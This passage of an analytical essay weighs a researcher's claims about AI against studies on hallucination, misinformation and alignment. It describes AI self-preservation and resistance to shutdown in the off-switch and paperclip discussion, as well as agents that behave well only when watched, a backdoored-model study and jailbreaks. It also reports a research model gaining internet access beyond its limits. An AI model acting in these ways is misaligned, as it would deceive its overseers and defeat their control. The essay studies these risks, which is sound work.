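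Two trials from 2026 also had opposite results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses at an American university, with 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

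These trials measured scores and grades, so they provide evidence about whether students learn but little evidence about whether they have ideas. They are still evidence against the claim that using AI always leaves people knowing less. A student who works through a problem with a tutor has more knowledge to recombine afterwards, unlike one who copies the answer.

### Three biographies

In *Love and Loathing in the Time of ChatGPT* (2023), Minai asked ChatGPT for biographies of himself and of William Balder, a professor he had invented. He also asked about "Grimus Caterwaul", first without context and then identifying Caterwaul as a professor at Cincinnati.

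These names are well chosen. Minai knows his own life, so he could spot mistakes that a stranger would miss. Balder isn't a real person, so every detail in a biography of him must be false, however plausible it sounds. Caterwaul's name stays the same while the context changes, which tests whether a respectable job is enough to make the AI invent a career for an absurd person.

Next-word prediction makes such biographies easy to produce. After "William Balder is a professor of", "history" and "chemistry" are both reasonable continuations. Once "history" is in the text, a doctorate in history becomes likely, and then a book. Each step is plausible given the previous one, whether or not Balder exists.

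In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues worked out part of the mathematics of hallucination. They consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after basic training. They also blame the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that always guesses will never score worse than one that admits ignorance.

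Minai's test clearly shows that a problem exists, but a handful of prompts can't show how common it is. A system that makes things up half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of doing so on four prompts in a row. Prompts about people who don't exist also encourage invention, and most users ask about things that do exist. The test covered only one early system, the ChatGPT of early 2023, which its developers have replaced many times since.

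### How often models guess now

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a better measure, AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models can decline to answer. Its main index adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

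The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% in November, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

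A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gives a false answer to 59% of the questions it doesn't get right, not that 59% of its answers are false. If it gets 60 of 100 questions right, it gives about 24 false answers out of 84, or 29%. A model that gets only 50 right but has a rate of 4% gives two false answers out of 52. (The numbers of correct answers are invented.) A reader who can't check the answers is much safer with the second model, even though it gets fewer questions right.

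A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model could get a perfect one by refusing every question. Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. But the differences between the leading companies' models are large enough to show that LLMs don't have to bluff constantly. Minai identified a real weakness, but developers have a good deal of control over how much of it remains.

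### False text that comes back as fact

Minai expected false text from chatbots to show up in search results as fact. If someone publishes a chatbot's made-up claim on a web page and a search engine indexes the page, the next person who looks up the claim finds what seems to be a source.

This happened within a year of his essay. *Chatbot Hallucinations Are Poisoning Web Search* (Will Knight, *Wired*, 2023) describes the case. The researcher Daniel Griffin had asked two chatbots about "A Short History of Searching", a nonexistent 1948 paper supposedly by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Both chatbots summarised it. Griffin posted their answers on his blog as examples of error, and Microsoft's Bing then presented the paper to users as real.

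One case shows only that the loop is possible. There is more evidence about people who feed it on purpose, which also bears on Minai's fear of deliberate manipulation. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard also found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Web search had enabled them to answer questions about recent events, but it also gave them propaganda to draw on. NewsGuard builds its prompts around known falsehoods, so ordinary users should see lower rates.

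Manipulation can also happen within a conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This supports Minai's concern fairly strongly, though the participants had agreed to take part, and it is harder to get people to sit through a political argument at home.

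### Micro-plagiarism

Minai uses "micro-plagiarism" to mean borrowing in pieces too small to trace. A chatbot's paragraph may draw on thousands of writers without containing a sentence that any of them could recognise as their own.

This complaint fits badly with *Google It!* If people invent things by recombining what they have absorbed, then human writers are micro-plagiarists too, and few could say where they picked up a particular phrase. The theory also seems to imply that an LLM should be very inventive, since it has absorbed more text than any person could read and holds it all in one network. Minai could answer that people recombine experiences as well as words, and that they have reasons for wanting a new idea. But these differences in grounding and motive don't make an LLM's borrowing any worse than a person's.

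The practical part of his complaint is stronger, because a reader who can't trace a claim can't judge it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found serious problems with sources in 31% of the answers, including missing and misleading attributions. But the study deals with credit for whole news reports. Borrowing that is untraceable by definition is hard to measure, so Minai's larger claim remains untested.

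### Trust and control

Minai also feared that people would trust these systems because they think of machines as objective. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that users generally overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, and that longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length added no accuracy. This confirms that people trust chatbots too much, but a belief in objectivity may not be the reason, since people also tend to believe a person who talks fluently and at length.

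Misplaced trust matters more when a wrong answer has consequences. Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on the practicalities of voting. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The figure was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. The test didn't measure how many voters believed the wrong answers or missed a deadline because of them.

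His last worry was that people would hand control to machines that are still "sub-human". That word only partly fits the leading models, which now surpass nearly everyone at mathematics but still make mistakes about polling places. The danger he describes, though, does not depend on how clever the machine is. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a very simple program to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had earned nothing and properly claimed benefits. The government demanded money from more than 400,000 people on this basis, and left it to them to prove that the program was wrong.

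## Does he think AI could escape human control?

Minai thinks AI could escape human control, but he has changed his mind about how close the danger is. In 2019 he wrote that autonomous intelligence with a body was the path to "Skynet and Ultron", the murderous machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and that it was far off. In *Love and Loathing in the Time of ChatGPT* (2023), he called an AI takeover a "remote fantasy". He saw a nearer danger in people giving control to primitive systems, and Robodebt shows how much harm that can do.

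He devoted one essay to the subject, *Thinking Through the Risks of AI* (3 April 2023). He opens it by asking how intelligent ChatGPT is, and his "simple answer" is that it isn't. His other essays discuss severe risk only in passages. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, he names agents built on LLMs as a likely critical factor in how dangerous AI becomes. An agent is a program in which the LLM picks an action, such as running code or sending an email, receives the result and picks the next action. A chatbot's answer usually does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent can act by itself.

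These statements are more consistent than they seem. Minai associates the danger with autonomy, and ChatGPT had very little autonomy in early 2023. But in 2019 he expected dangerous autonomy to come with a body, and an agent that runs code doesn't need one.

### Does unpredictable mean uncontrollable?

Minai's general reason for doubting that people can control advanced AI comes from his work on complex systems. He concludes that because the large-scale behaviour of such a system arises from the bottom up, nobody can predict it by studying the parts separately or control it from the top down. An ant colony, for example, has no leader through which someone could control the other ants.

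His claim about prediction is well supported, but his conclusion about control doesn't follow from it. Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x). Two starting values that differ by a billionth give completely different results after about 30 steps, because the gap roughly doubles each time. Forecasting x for long therefore requires knowing the starting value extremely precisely. But if x is exactly 0.75, it stays there. If it drifts to 0.76, the next value is 0.7296, which is about twice as far off in the other direction. Adding twice the original drift of 0.01 to that value gives 0.7496, which is almost back on target. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that small, well-timed adjustments can steady many chaotic systems.

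Selection and limits don't require detailed prediction either. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years by keeping seed from the best plants, without knowing any genetics. A farmer who can't predict where a bull will run can still be fairly sure that a fence will contain it.

But an intelligent agent, unlike a farmer's wheat, might find weaknesses in the controls on it or behave well only while someone is watching. Intelligence is therefore a better reason than complexity to doubt that control will work, since the weather is also complex but doesn't try to get around our precautions.

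The argument from self-organisation also fits today's trained models only loosely. Developers choose what a model trains on and what counts as success. They can copy the finished model, give it the same problem thousands of times and go back to an earlier version if they don't like the results. Nobody can do these things with an ant colony. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) also point out in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that an LLM doesn't update its weights while people are using it.

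This makes statistical testing useful. If developers run 100,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, even if they don't understand any of the model's weights. This holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Minai argues that a generally intelligent agent will keep learning. The tests show what the agent was like when it was tested, and a year of experience may change it. His argument that AI could escape human control is therefore much stronger for the continually learning agents he expects than for a model with fixed weights.

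### Bounded alignment

Minai sets out that case in *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper he wrote alone. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit human norms and preferences. He argues that perfect alignment is impossible, even in principle, for a powerful AGI agent. He proposes a lower standard, "bounded alignment", under which the agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects. The name comes from Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people with limited time and knowledge settle for a good enough choice. Minai thinks we should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

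He gives several reasons for lowering the standard. People disagree about values, so there is no single set to align an agent with. The agent will meet situations that nobody anticipated, and its values will emerge and change as it deals with them. It may also perceive the world so differently from us that we share no terms for agreeing on values.

He illustrates this last problem with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, which argued that humans can't imagine how a bat experiences the world. Minai adds that we still understand a lot about animals because we share many of their drives. A bee stings when someone swats at it, just as people fight back. An AGI agent with no family, no fear of poison and no prospect of old age would be harder to understand. LLMs complicate the comparison because they learn from human writing and can discuss old age at length,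 but a model can describe human motives well without sharing them.

The standard of bounded alignment is less reassuring when there are many agents, and Minai imagines millions or billions of small, independent ones. Suppose a billion agents each make 100 decisions a day and 99.99% of the decisions are acceptable. That leaves ten million unacceptable decisions every day. Most might be no worse than a rude email, but the definition covers only how often agents misbehave and how many people mind, not how bad the worst case is. People's failures are also fairly independent of one another, but Minai says that AGI agents could easily copy their minds, and a million copies could all fail in the same way at the same time.

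### Can a useful agent be obedient?

The paper's central argument is that there is a trade-off between an agent's safety and its performance. Minai calls the qualities that make an agent safe, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, "S-attributes", and those that let it perform well "P-attributes". He lists 13 P-attributes, including autonomy, self-motivation, creativity, imagination and lifelong learning. He says even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all of them, because otherwise it would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. But an agent that can imagine, plan and act by itself can also deceive, disobey and do harm.

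This is convincing for imagination. A nursing-home robot has to imagine a patient falling in order to prevent it, and the same ability could help it cause a fall. It is less convincing for self-motivation. The robot must set itself sub-goals, such as fetching a chair before a patient gets tired, but these can all serve a purpose that somebody else gave it, just as a satnav can find a new route around an accident without choosing a new destination.

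Minai argues that an AI able to choose its own means would also choose its own ends, partly because he defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf". If engineers built a highly intelligent system that served people and had no purposes of its own, it wouldn't be AGI in his sense, and much of his argument wouldn't apply to it.

Such a servant could still be dangerous. Minai mentions the thought experiment about an AI that does enormous harm in the course of making paperclips. He takes it to show that nobody can specify a goal completely enough to exclude every harmful result. An agent with a borrowed goal may also resist being stopped, since a robot can't look after its patients when it is switched off. So a wish to survive could arise even in an AI built without animal drives.

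### Training, monitoring and off switches

Developers usually train a base model on a huge amount of data and then teach it to prefer acceptable answers. Minai compares this to civilising an adult raised by wolves, and says it produces only "a thin veneer of civility". His evidence includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. He also cites Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who found that LLMs develop coherent systems of values as they grow, and that some models valued themselves above humans.

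Evan Hubinger and colleagues provide further support in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Later standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Because the researchers had planted it deliberately, the experiment shows that later training can fail to remove a bad tendency, but not that ordinary training creates one.

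Minai would teach values from the beginning and in stages, as parents do with children, so that the agent develops a conscience. He admits that even this may fail under stress or bad influences. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested a much simpler version of the idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They automatically scored training text for faults such as offensive language, and used the scores while small models were still learning to write. These models produced less objectionable text than models corrected only afterwards. The result is encouraging for Minai's proposal, although a conscience involves more than avoiding objectionable text.

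He has less faith in watching agents after their release. He argues that monitoring depends on people anticipating every way an agent might fail, and that it won't scale to agents that can out-think us. Methods that examine a network's internal representations give only indirect and incomplete information about alignment. He dismisses kill switches as "both counterproductive and futile", but he barely explains why. A switch might be futile if billions of agents are running independently, and it might be counterproductive if an agent that wants to survive sees the person holding the switch as a threat.

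But an agent can have a good reason to leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell considered a robot designed to do what its owner wants but uncertain what that is. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting an owner who knows the answer decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the plan then goes ahead only if it is good.

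But the result depends on the owner judging well. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting the owner decide is worth 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. An agent much cleverer than its owner might conclude that the owner is wrong that often. So the result answers Minai's objection only for agents that remain unsure what people want and trust people to know what they want.

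### Dogs, wolves and foxes

Minai's alternative is for engineers to give agents innate characteristics that make them easy to align, rather than try to tame them afterwards. He also wants engineers to design agents so that agents and humans can understand each other's minds. He expects this to be easier if agents resemble animals in how they process information and in what drives them.

He also took part in the August 2025 workshop behind *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a paper by Fellous and colleagues to which he contributed a statement called "Natural AI". NeuroAI is AI that draws on neuroscience. *NeuroAI and Beyond* shares much of his outlook. It hypothesises that general intelligence needs an autonomous system with a body, though a body may not be enough, and suggests that the ability to sense pain and pleasure could be the basis for artificial emotions.

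An obvious objection to giving machines animal drives is that such drives are what make AI dangerous. Ali Hossaini, of King's College London, argues that strong agency of a biological kind is a nearer threat than superintelligence. Bacteria and insects aren't clever but pursue their own survival very effectively, whereas current AI systems pursue only the goals people assign them. On this view, an engineer who adds animal drives to a machine removes one of its best safety features.

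Minai replies that developers who want general intelligence will have to add drives anyway, so they should choose familiar ones. But familiar drives include bad ones, such as dominance-seeking. Minai himself says it arises from self-preservation, and he doesn't explain how to keep self-preservation without it. He does list "what characteristics must explicitly be avoided" among the questions researchers still have to answer.

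Another objection is that dogs are the product of thousands of years of selection. This may matter less than it seems, because selection can change behavior within tens of generations, and developers can produce new versions of a model much faster than animals breed. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him, reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that 18% of pups were in the tamest group by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. Foxes in this group whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters.

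Foxes, however, don't know what the experiment is for. If an agent can tell that its developers keep only the friendly versions, some of the versions they keep may only appear friendly. Even a sincerely friendly agent can do harm. Surveys from the early 2000s suggested that dogs bit about 4.5 million Americans a year, and most people still like dogs. That is roughly what bounded alignment looks like when the agent is smaller than its owner and easy to confine.

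Minai ends the paper by warning that if AGI agents become much more intelligent than humans, we may be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees can constrain ours. He thinks we must either accept this risk or hope that true AGI never arrives.

He advises policymakers not to count on complete control, or to assume that future AI will run in data centres where people can test and update it. He also thinks AGI will be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, because people will use it for almost everything. He asks whether developers could keep to a limited number of well-understood types of agent, like species of animals. People could then learn what to expect from each type, although a flaw in one type might affect every agent of that type.

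Minai doesn't seriously consider a policy of not building such agents. Someone who fears them and is not quite convinced that they can be tamed might be happy with AI that has no purposes of its own, which he called "glorified screwdrivers".

### The pause at OpenAI

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

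Limited internet access is far from a takeover, and the incident doesn't show that the model wanted to be free. But a leading company considered the failure serious enough to stop its most important work for 11 days, so "remote fantasy" seems too dismissive a description of what developers needed to prepare for. Minai's concern about agents in *The Ghost in the Machine* has held up better, because internet access matters far more for a system that can act than for one that only answers questions.

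The pause also suggests that off switches are not always futile. OpenAI could stop its models because they were running on computers it controlled. But at an assumed 100 words a second, one copy of a model could write 3,500 words in the 35 seconds before it stopped, enough for many emails. And no company can switch off a model that people have downloaded and are running on their own machines, a situation closer to the future Minai expects.
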